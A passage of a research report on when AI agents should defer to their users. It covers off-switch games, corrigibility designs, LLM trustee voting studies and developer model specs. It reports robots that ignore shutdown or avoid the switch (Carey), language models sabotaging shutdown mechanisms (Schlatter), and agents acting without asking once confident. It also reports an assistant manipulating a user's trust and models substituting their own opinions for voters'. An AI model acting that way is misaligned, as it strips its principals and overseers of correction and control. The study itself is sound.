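Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a small assistance game to ask when a robot would let a human switch it off. Suppose Maya's agent is considering an action that it thinks is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell Maya what it plans to do and wait, and she either allows the action or switches the agent off. If Maya never makes a mistake, the three choices are worth:

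acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

switching itself off: 0

waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is best because Maya stops the action only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is a version of the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The argument depends on Maya choosing according to whether the action is good for her. It gives a robot no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, which would stop good and bad actions alike.

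Now suppose Maya makes the wrong choice with probability e. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

waiting = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below 1/3. If she errs more often than that, the agent does better by acting without her.

The threshold depends heavily on how sure the agent is. Suppose it has learned more about Maya and now thinks the action is good with probability 0.98. Acting is worth 9.8 − 0.4 = 9.4, and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so waiting is better only if her error rate e is below 0.4 / 10.2, or about 3.9%. At a confidence of 0.999, the threshold is about 0.2%. An agent that is certain the action is good has no reason to wait for anyone who sometimes makes mistakes. The agent tolerates fewer errors as it grows more confident because it has less to learn from Maya, even if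 she is as careful as before.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also considers a human who may be irrational. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the irrational human in the 2017 paper always picks the worse option, which they consider unrealistic. In the original off-switch paper, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of its formula, someone who errs 12% of the time over a gain of 10 errs less than 2% of the time over a loss of 20. Waiting is then worth about 7.0 in the first case above, compared with 4 for acting. But at a confidence of 0.98, waiting is worth about 8.6 and acting 9.4, so the agent still stops deferring once it is sure enough.

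The calculation also leaves out the burden of interrupting Maya. If each interruption lowers the payoff by 0.5, waiting is worth at most 9.3 at a confidence of 0.98, and the agent should act without asking even if she never makes a mistake.

### What obedience costs

In some cases nobody would want the agent to defer to the person using it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) similarly says that a car should give up control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

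Milli and colleagues study a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the human wants, then takes the best action according to that estimate. They prove that, if its model of the human is right, such a robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order. The two do equally well only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot that obeys every order repeats the human's mistakes, as an exact copy of Maya would.

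In the simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only orders that were the best available action. When humans made more mistakes, the robot eventually gained more from disobeying them, but it learned more slowly because their orders were less informative.

These results depend on the robot's model of what people care about. Suppose Maya's agent assumes that only price and flood cover matter in an insurance policy. She orders Policy A, but Policy B is cheaper and neither covers floods, so the agent concludes that she has made a mistake and buys Policy B. If she chose Policy A for the way the insurer handled her old claim, the agent has overruled her because its model doesn't include claims handling.

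Milli and colleagues found that a robot that ignores some of the features a person cares about is less obedient than it should be, and can do worse than one that simply obeys. A robot that also considers irrelevant features is more obedient than it needs to be, but it eventually gets the full benefit of acting on its own estimate. So a designer who is unsure what Maya cares about should include too many features rather than too few.

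Milli and colleagues also propose a way for one type of robot to check whether its model of what the person wants is missing something. If the model is right, this robot should follow nearly any first order, because many different preferences could explain a single order. The robot can therefore obey for, say, ten orders and calculate whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If the answer is often no, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this recovered some of what robots had lost because their models lacked features, and it did no lasting harm to the others. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

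### Agents that are sure and wrong

An agent can also be wrong about how often Maya makes mistakes. Suppose she errs 5% of the time, but her agent believes she errs 40% of the time. In the first off-switch example, it calculates that waiting is worth 8 − 12 × 0.4 = 3.2, so it acts, which has an expected value of 4. Waiting was actually worth 8 − 12 × 0.05 = 7.4. Milli and colleagues prove that misjudging how rational the human is can change the behaviour of a robot that averages over everything she might want. At least under their simple model of human error, it doesn't affect a cruder robot that picks the single goal that makes her orders most likely.

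Such misjudgments can arise when an agent asks its user a question she can't answer. Maya may be unable to say whether loyalty to an insurer is worth £210. If her agent makes her choose anyway, she may pick one answer in March and the other in June. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person in this position looks irrational to the agent, although she has made no mistake. The agent then has less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't compare the options, which the usual methods of collecting human ratings don't allow.

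Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines a programming error in the reward function. A robot has a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so that robot calculates the risky option as worth either 2 or 54. Both numbers are more than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the human orders, even though it can still learn about θ from her orders. In 5% of cases, the robot has this error and θ is 1, so the result is −50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the other cases can gain.

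If the human then orders the faulty robot to shut down, it ignores her for the same reason. The theorems about deference assume that the robot's reward function is correct except for the unknown θ, and that the robot has the right probabilities for θ. Carey argues that relying on these assumptions defeats the purpose of an off switch, which should work when everything else has failed. A designer could try to make the robot uncertain about everything that might matter, but nobody can do that much computation, and any shortcut may leave something out.

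Even without a programming error, an agent that has learned all it can from Maya will stop deferring to her. A defender can answer that it should, because her corrections are mistakes if the agent knows what she wants, and it still has a reason to ask if she has facts that it lacks. But the agent stops deferring when it is confident, whether or not it is right. The calculation also treats Maya's decision as the only way to learn what she wants, while her agent has ten years of her mail to consult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

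Designers can't solve this by keeping the agent permanently unsure of what its user wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that an agent more uncertain than its evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Reading actions as signals

A robot can become impossible to correct even if its goal is simple and its code has no faults. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape 1 needs two more blocks at the side, and Shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top.

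The robot assumes that the human plays as if she were alone. For Shape 1 she must start at the side, but for Shape 2 she could start in either place. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely if she wants Shape 1. If the robot gave Shape 1 a probability of b beforehand, it now gives it

2b / (1 + b)

Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the human wanting Shape 1. If she starts at the side, that probability rises to 1/3. The robot still thinks she is more likely to want Shape 2, so it puts its own block on top and completes Shape 2. If she starts on top, the robot is sure that she wants Shape 2 and completes it by putting its block at the side. A human who wants Shape 1 cannot get it whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants Shape 2.

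In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution, the robot treats her move as a message. It imagines a human who knows how the simple robot above would interpret each move and who picks the move that steers that robot best. A block on top leaves the simple robot with no doubt about Shape 2, so a human who wanted Shape 2 would have put it there. The robot can therefore infer Shape 1 as soon as she puts a block at the side, however sure it was of Shape 2 before. It needs only one round of this reasoning, in which the imagined human responds to the simple robot and the real robot responds to the imagined human. The computation is no harder than planning with a known goal.

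The guarantee covers only games in which every goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signalling. It also assumes that the human is perfectly rational. If she is only close to rational, the method can fail when the robot initially assigns a high probability to the wrong goal, because the right signal can be only slightly better than a wrong one. So far the evidence is a proof and simulations of the block example.

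Other researchers have worried that a robot of this kind will treat actions as messages when they weren't meant that way. Maya might open the page for Policy C by accident, and her agent might take that as a request. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that people have more control over the result when a robot responds strongly to their actions, even if its model of them is inaccurate. That seems right for a choice Maya can reverse with another click, but less so for a payment.

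### Facts that only the agent knows

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, an agent has some code that might delete a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

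| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4. The best agent therefore sometimes acts without asking the user, even though both are perfectly rational and want the same thing.

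The user gains from this, so anyone who trusts the model has no reason to object. But an agent trained in such situations may learn to act without asking, and then do so even when its estimates are wrong.

One remedy is for the agent to tell the user what it knows. If it could say which kind of code it had, she could decide correctly every time, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always leave the decision to a rational human who knows everything it knows. There is no simple rule when the human knows only part of it, and in some of their examples, telling the human a little more, or allowing the agent a short message, makes the best agent defer less.

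Maya's agent should therefore send her the relevant facts along with any request for permission. For the average clause, it should tell her how much the clause could cut a payout. Sometimes the agent's reasons will be too long or too technical for her to absorb, and the problem will remain.

### Wants that the agent can change

The last rule of CIRL keeps θ fixed, but people's wants change, and an agent that chooses which offers Maya sees will influence hers. An agent in the game gains nothing by changing her wants, because its reward depends on what she wanted at the start. But because it assumes θ is fixed, it has to treat her later choices as evidence of what she wanted all along. If years of price comparisons have taught Maya to think only about price, the agent will infer that she never cared about anything else, and will detect no problem with how it chose the offers.

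Asking the user may not help, because the agent can influence the answer. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes an assistant that builds a user's trust because trusting users are easier to assist. The user then agrees to things he would have refused before he knew the assistant. He consents each time, but partly because of the trust the assistant built.

The fix for approval-directed agents, judging every plan by what the present Hugh would say, would help here too. An agent that served the wants Maya has today would not try to replace them with easier ones. But it would have no reason to help her through a change she might later be glad of, and it would need a way to tell such a change from one it had caused. Spizzirri concludes that no fixed description of a person's values is enough for a highly autonomous agent, and that designers should build agents whose values keep developing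 through interaction. Spizzirri accepts that nobody knows whether this is achievable. This objection has the least developed answer of all the objections to assistance.

Spizzirri also questions whether θ exists. A reward function puts everything Maya values on one scale, but some philosophers, following Isaiah Berlin, deny that loyalty, freedom and safety can be measured on one scale. If they are right, an agent that learns θ must have invented part of it.

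### Making deference a goal of its own

In all these cases, the agent defers only because it expects to learn something. A designer could instead require it to defer. Carey tests the simplest version, a robot whose code makes it shut down when told to. This works in the example with the programming error, where the human orders the safe option and then a shutdown. A robot without the error obeys the first order and earns 1. A robot with the error takes the first step towards the risky option, then shuts down and earns 0, so the average payoff is 0.9.

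It stops working if the faulty robot can act in a way that leaves nobody able to give it the order, because it expects more reward that way. Carey considers two fixes. If the designer adds a large reward for shutting down, robots that work properly shut down too. If the designer sets the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot expects from continuing, the outcome depends on whether avoiding the switch slightly lowers or raises the robot's reward.

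*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores. In order of importance, they reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights so far apart that doing the task well can't make up for failing to defer.

If the agent in the off-switch example has a confidence of 0.98 and Maya errs 10% of the time, acting is worth 9.4 on the task alone and waiting is worth 8.78, so an ordinary assisting agent acts. In Nayebi's design, waiting also earns +1 for deference, and acting without permission earns −1. If the task counts once and deference counts 25 times (leaving out the three middle scores), waiting is worth 33.78 and acting −15.6. The agent therefore waits, which leaves Maya worse off by an average of 0.62 per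 decision. It would wait even if it were certain.

Nayebi proves that the result holds regardless of what the human and the agent each know, which answers Garber and colleagues. The score for keeping the off switch usable is meant to prevent the switch avoidance seen in Carey's robot. The agent would still have to learn the five scores from data, and Nayebi shows that its chance of breaking a rule is at most proportional to the errors in what it learns. This bound is useful only if the errors are small, and a wrong deference score is as hard to notice as a wrong θ.

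Nayebi proves that an agent can accept correction without being good, or be good without accepting correction. To show that his agent helps people on balance, he has to assume that the human stops it whenever its plan looks worse than stopping, and that stopping is not itself harmful. Maya would often fail the first condition because she isn't watching. The second fails on the night her cover lapses, because stopping the agent then would harm her.

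Benavoli and colleagues give absolute priority to a narrower requirement, that the agent shut down when the human tells it to. Avoiding shutdown after that command is infinitely worse than failing at the task. Without the command, the agent continues its task. This suits a personal agent better than asking permission every time, though it protects Maya only from mistakes she notices.

Writing the priority into an agent's instructions doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and normally outranks the user's. These models are old, and their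 developers didn't train them by solving assistance games.

### Serving wants or serving welfare

CIRL doesn't specify what θ stands for. Benavoli and colleagues quote principles for assistance games in which the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about those preferences. A designer could also let θ stand for Maya's welfare without changing the mathematics. Welfare here means what is good for her whether or not she wants it, as in the best-interests standard for patients.

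The difference appears when Maya has seen the flood map, understands it and still orders Policy A. An agent that serves her preferences can ignore the order only if it believes the order doesn't reflect what she really wants. She can dispute that, and the agent can test it by explaining the problem and asking again, since her second answer is strong evidence about her preferences. An agent that serves her welfare can accept that she wants Policy A and buy Policy C anyway. It overrules her openly, and it has little reason to change its decision if she repeats the order.

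The off-switch calculation suggests that the second agent will also defer less. People choose against their welfare more often than against their wants, because they sometimes sacrifice their welfare deliberately. Suppose 5% of Maya's decisions are wrong by the standard of her preferences and 40% are wrong by the standard of her welfare. In the first example, waiting is worth 7.4 to the agent that serves her preferences, so it waits. Waiting is worth only 3.2 to the agent that serves her welfare, and acting is worth 4, so that agent acts.

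Welfare is also harder to learn. Maya's choices are evidence of what she wants, but inferring what is good for her also requires a theory of what makes a life go well, which somebody has to supply. The best argument for aiming at welfare is still that people sometimes want things that harm them. But even a correct theory of welfare would not guarantee that people stay in charge. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with a settled and correct welfare goal would have no reason to destroy the people it serves, but could still have a reason to make sure they never use their power to overrule it.

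## Simulated voters represented in two ways

Suppose Maya's council holds a referendum on a local tax to pay for flood defences, and her agent can fill in her ballot. She has voted against every new tax for twenty years, but the defences would protect her house. The agent can vote no, as she would, or vote yes in her interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the same choice for politicians. A delegate follows the expressed preferences of their constituents, while a trustee follows their own judgment of what is best. Voting as a delegate is close to imitation, and voting as a trustee to assistance, especially the kind that serves welfare.

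### Burke and Pitkin

Edmund Burke made the best-known case for trustees in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in November 1774. Bristol had just elected him to Parliament along with a colleague who thought that voters' instructions should bind their members. Burke replied that a representative should give his constituents' wishes "great weight", but betrays them if he gives up his judgment to their opinion. He argued that members of Parliament decide after a debate that voters, perhaps three hundred miles away, haven't heard. He also argued that a member serves the whole nation and should not support a local interest that clearly harms everyone else.

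The argument about distance applies to a personal agent, which may have read the flood survey when Maya hasn't, but the argument about the nation doesn't, since a personal agent is supposed to work for one person. Andrew Rehfeld's 2009 analysis, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates three things that the old distinction treats as one: whose good a representative aims at, whose judgment they use, and how far they respond to the threat of losing their position. Burke did face that threat when he acted against his constituents' wishes, and he withdrew from the poll in 1780 after seeing that he couldn't win.

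In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin argues that a representative must act in the principal's interest, but that the principal can also judge for themselves and must not end up objecting to what the representative does in their name. The principal's wishes don't have to dictate every action, but they must be able to make a difference. By this standard, Maya's agent could vote for the flood defences if she would accept its reasons, but not if she has heard them and still says no.

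### How a model votes as a trustee

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, compared the two roles using language models. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on behalf of each person. They voted on ten contested policies, such as more immigration and universal healthcare, and on five policies about subjects where experts largely agree (carbon emissions, genetically modified food, vaccination, fluoride in water and free trade). Each policy also had a second wording that took the opposite side.

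As a delegate, the model read a biography and predicted that person's vote. As a trustee, it scored how good each result would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in the short term and in the long term. A formula then combined the scores:

value of a result = w × short-term score + (1 − w) × long-term score

Here w is the weight on the short term, and the trustee votes for the result with the higher value. One of the biographies describes Maria, a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. A Claude model gave universal healthcare 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and gave going without it 75 and 50. With w at 0.8, the values are:

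yes: 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 70 = 58

no: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70

So the trustee votes no. With w at 0.2, yes is worth 67 and no is worth 55, so it votes yes. The two are equal when w is 0.5. The trustee's vote therefore depends on w, which somebody other than Maria has chosen. As a delegate, the model voted no, because Maria values fiscal conservatism.

In a second version, the model scored six consecutive five-year periods, and each period had a fixed fraction of the previous one's weight. If the fraction is one half, the last period has 1/32 of the first one's weight. The results below are averages of both versions, with most of the weight on the long term.

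### What changed when the models became trustees

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model, without any biography, whether each policy would benefit society. They call the answer the model's default. On contested policies, every model voted in line with its default more often as a trustee than as a delegate:

| Model | Agreement with default, as delegate | Agreement with default, as trustee |
| --- | --- | --- |
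| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

For example, all four models favoured more immigration by default. Averaged across the models, 59% of delegate votes supported it, compared with 92% of trustee votes.

On the policies with expert consensus, most models moved toward the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from about 75% to nearly 100%. Claude Sonnet's agreement with experts rose by 17 percentage points and Claude Haiku's by 4. GPT-4o mini was the exception, and its agreement fell on average. As a trustee, it voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97% of the profiles and also voted to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them.

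The movement toward experts is the paper's best argument for trustees, but it is weaker than it looks because the models' defaults almost always matched the expert view on these five subjects. A trustee that reasons well about a voter's interests would therefore give the same results as one that merely votes its own opinion. Telling the two apart would require a policy on which the model's default differs from the expert view.

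The shift also varied between groups of voters. On contested policies, agreement with the default rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles, hardly changed for independents (78% to 81%) and fell for Democrats (92% to 86%), so the gap between the two parties shrank from 73 points to 24. Part of this narrowing may be because the delegates were too partisan to begin with, as copies of real people tend to exaggerate differences between groups. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for profiles with incomes under $50,000 and from 73% to 78% for those with incomes over $100,000.

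### Whether the shift is bias

Some of the shift may reflect the voters' real interests. Another biography describes Margaret, a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored having the pension 85 and 90, and going without it 50 and 40. Margaret would probably be better off with the pension. Several of the contested policies give people money or services, and poorer voters would gain from those whatever the model's politics. This explanation is less convincing for immigration, where the effect on any one voter is small and disputed.

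Even if the scores for Margaret are right, they may not settle how to vote for her. If she opposes the pension because she thinks people should save for themselves, she is voting on what she thinks is right for the country, not miscalculating her own interests. The trustee was asked only what would be good for her. This problem rarely arises with home insurance, which mainly affects the buyer. But a vote affects everybody, so an agent that votes purely for Maya's benefit could misrepresent her even if it understands her welfare perfectly.

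### Whether larger models are more opinionated trustees

Fulay and colleagues report that the larger model in each pair changed more between the two roles. On contested policies, agreement with the model's default rose by 15 points for Claude Sonnet and 13 for Claude Haiku, and by 20 for GPT-4o and about 10 for GPT-4o mini. This suggests that a more capable model adds more of its own opinion when inferring what is good for someone. But there are only two pairs, and the Claude models differ by only two points.

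The paper's detailed figures also point to a different explanation. The smaller models seem to have scored almost anything as good for the voter if the question proposed it. In the first wording of the contested policies, where the models' default was usually yes, the smaller models changed more than the larger ones. Averaged over those ten statements, Haiku changed by 20 points and Sonnet by 16, while GPT-4o mini changed by 31 and GPT-4o by 26. In the opposite wording, where the default was usually no, Haiku's agreement rose by only about 7 points and GPT-4o mini's fell. The smaller models' tendency to favor whatever was proposed pushed them toward their defaults in the first wording and away from them in the second, so the two effects partly cancelled.

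The larger models may therefore have been more consistent rather than more opinionated. Maya could discover GPT-4o mini's inconsistency by asking it about tariffs twice, but a trustee's lean is harder for her to detect if it stays the same however she phrases the question. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of trustees could concentrate a great deal of power in the companies that provide the models.

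These results don't measure anyone's interests, because the voters were invented and the models being tested supplied the scores for what was good for those voters. The models are also now far behind the best ones. Fulay and colleagues want tests with real people, including tests of whether people would endorse a trustee once they understood the trade-off.

### Voting for real people

Delegates are easier to test on real people, who can say how they would vote. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used 8,719 choices made by 267 people during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Each choice was between two proposals from the programmes of the main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned several language models on half of the participants and had them predict the other half's choices from basic facts such as age, education and political leaning.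 The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted about 77% of these choices correctly, and three others predicted 69% to 70%.

The models mostly did better than a rule that assumes left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. They also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate with 65% to 77% accuracy, which the rule can't do. But they were all more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. Gudiño-Rosero balanced the training data between such groups before comparing them, so the difference isn't simply due to having fewer conservatives to learn from. In the MIT experiment, trustee votes also differed most from delegate votes for conservative profiles. A conservative principal would have reason to check either kind of agent more carefully.

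*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes using AI to represent people who own shares through a fund. These investors usually leave the fund's managers to vote on company proposals. Some funds now let investors choose a voting policy, but only 2% of those eligible joined a pilot at Vanguard, a large fund company. An AI representative would estimate the chance that each investor supports a measure, and the fund would add up the estimates, weighted by how much each person has invested. If one investor holds three quarters of the money and has a 40% chance of supporting a measure, and another holds the rest and has an 80% chance, estimated support is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 50%.

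The representatives would start as delegates. Later, they might vote as the investor would with the time and knowledge to study each proposal, which is close to approval-direction. A fund could test the first stage by asking investors how they would vote. It could test the second by paying a sample of investors to study a few proposals properly and comparing their votes with the predictions, though this would be expensive.

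### Speaking for someone in a group

Burke's argument about distance assumed that representatives debate before they vote. An agent that joins a debate has to respond to proposals its principal has never seen. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose judging such an agent by whether the group reaches an equally good outcome, as its members see it, when the agent replaces the person. Under this test, a difference in style between the agent and the person matters only if it affects how good the outcome is. Even a small difference can do so if the discussion magnifies it.

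Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on discussions among 2,290 people in Britain, in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement, and everyone criticised the draft before the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms in place of the participants. When fine-tuned models wrote them, the participants' estimated agreement with the revised statement fell little or not at all. A model produced those estimates, and the participants never judged the substitutes.

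When a model replaced only one person, an AI judge found the revised statement about equally close to the original whichever model had written the criticism. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator ignored unusual criticisms. If the group would have ignored Maya anyway, an agent that misrepresents her passes any test based on the outcome of a single procedure. Their formal definition guards against this by using the worst result over a range of procedures, but their experiment used only one. They intend such agents for simulating group decisions and don't recommend them as substitutes for people.

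In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) did ask the people being represented what they thought. The 746 Americans in the study divided budgets among AI safety priorities in three ways. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and decided. They thought being represented by an agent was about as fair as taking part. The other members of each discussion were AI agents playing invented people, so the study doesn't show how people would feel about missing a discussion with other people.

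Participants also changed their own budgets by slightly less when an agent spoke for them, 13.9 percentage points on average compared with 15.4. This is a small version of Burke's complaint that one group deliberates and another decides. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents moved the result further toward their principals' wishes when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on any of four other models. One person in the human study felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". An agent may therefore represent its principal faithfully but lose the argument because of the model it runs on.

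When agents are used for longer, their own opinions become a problem again. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents join discussions for their users, often without consulting them. On a measure of similarity where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their stored notes about users averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the models were filling gaps with their own views.

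Users could edit or withdraw anything their agents had written, and the site sent them weekly emails encouraging them to do so. Only 8 of the 91 users whose opinions came from agents hosted on the site revised one. Pitkin's standard requires that people not object to what a representative does for them, and most of these users didn't. But they may not have read what their agents wrote, and reading it may not be enough to tell whether it represents them. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) reports that people who helped design agents to represent them on home energy use endorsed the agents' views as their own, even where the agents' wording clearly differed from theirs. Many people have no settled opinion on home energy, so an agent may be supplying the opinion it then represents.

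## Personal agents with access to mail and money

Agents that send messages and spend money for their users are now ordinary products. Most run on language models tuned for reward, so they are closer to the tuned copies described earlier than to a pure imitator, Arthur or an assistance game. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, publish long documents about what their models should aim at, and neither document sets a single target.

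The products stop to ask at certain points. Wu and colleagues report that Muse seeks permission before it sends a message or buys something, and that dots brings decisions needing human judgment back to the user. They expect such agents to take over routine decisions gradually, with people stepping in at a few checkpoints, and they propose a score for measuring progress:

score = value delivered − λ × burden of oversight

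The value is net of running costs and always below 1. A burden of 1 means the user works as hard as she would without the agent, and λ sets how much her effort counts against the agent's score. If λ is 0.5 and Maya's agent delivers a value of 0.6 with a burden of 0.2, it scores 0.5. If it stopped asking her anything, so that the burden fell to 0 and the value to 0.55, its score would rise to 0.55. That may be a real improvement, but the value includes how useful the user thinks the agent is, so a bad purchase that Maya never notices might not lower it much.

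Wu and colleagues want agents to decide as the user would, but their examples include other aims. In one, a user tells her agent to buy an investment that would take her past a risk limit she chose earlier. The agent should pause the order and ask her, whereas an exact copy of an impulsive investor would buy.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people intend. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that instructions aren't enough on their own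 because more capable models will meet situations their instructions don't address.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that rejects several simple designs. A model that follows instructions only literally, or that optimises for immediate approval, fails in cases its users didn't foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they overlooked, or to more time to think.

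This closely resembles Christiano's proposal, in which Arthur predicts what Hugh would approve of after a few hours of reflection and acts on that prediction. OpenAI's model may use its prediction to decide what to bring up, but may not treat it as a decision the user has already made. If Maya dictates an angry email to her insurer, the agent can point out that she might regret it, but she decides whether to send it. Critics of patient preference predictors likewise argued that a prediction is not consent.

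The passage works best when the user can answer. Maya can't answer on the night her cover lapses, so the agent has only a prediction to go on. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Another new part of the Spec says the model should use memories and past conversations as evidence of what the user wants, an inference that assistance depends on. Mowshowitz says the model should adjust to what it knows without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request, and should use the information silently or naturally where it can. Silence is appropriate when an agent remembers that Maya likes short emails, but it is less suitable for purchases, because she can't correct an inference she doesn't know about.

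The Spec also has a new section on human oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, models should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. This makes deference a separate rule, as in Nayebi's design, though the Spec does not express it mathematically.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that its models should not pursue it autonomously. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who uses them.

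### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published the current form of its constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to weigh a person's immediate request, read neither too literally nor too liberally, along with their deeper goals. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them. Claude should also consider unstated standards, such as staying in the programming language the person already uses. It should respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, and care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

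These passages and the ones from the Model Spec match the report's targets only roughly:

| Passage | Document | Closest target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look past the literal instruction to the intent | both | assistance (wants) |
| Keep to the person's unstated standards | constitution | partly imitation, since habits are the evidence |
| Consider what the user would think with more information and time | Model Spec | approval-direction, for advice only |
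| Allow the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection | constitution | approval-direction |
| Give weight to long-term wellbeing | constitution | assistance (welfare) |
| Leave people to decide their own affairs | both | deference |

Mowshowitz thinks the Model Spec and the constitution differ mainly in form. The Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and the October update widened the gap. The difference probably matters little in practice for Maya. If she has seen the flood map and still orders Policy A, both documents support buying it. An agent that gives weight to her long-term wellbeing has slightly more reason to mention floods before she asks.

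Neither document guarantees behaviour. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's own admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### What a human agent would owe Maya

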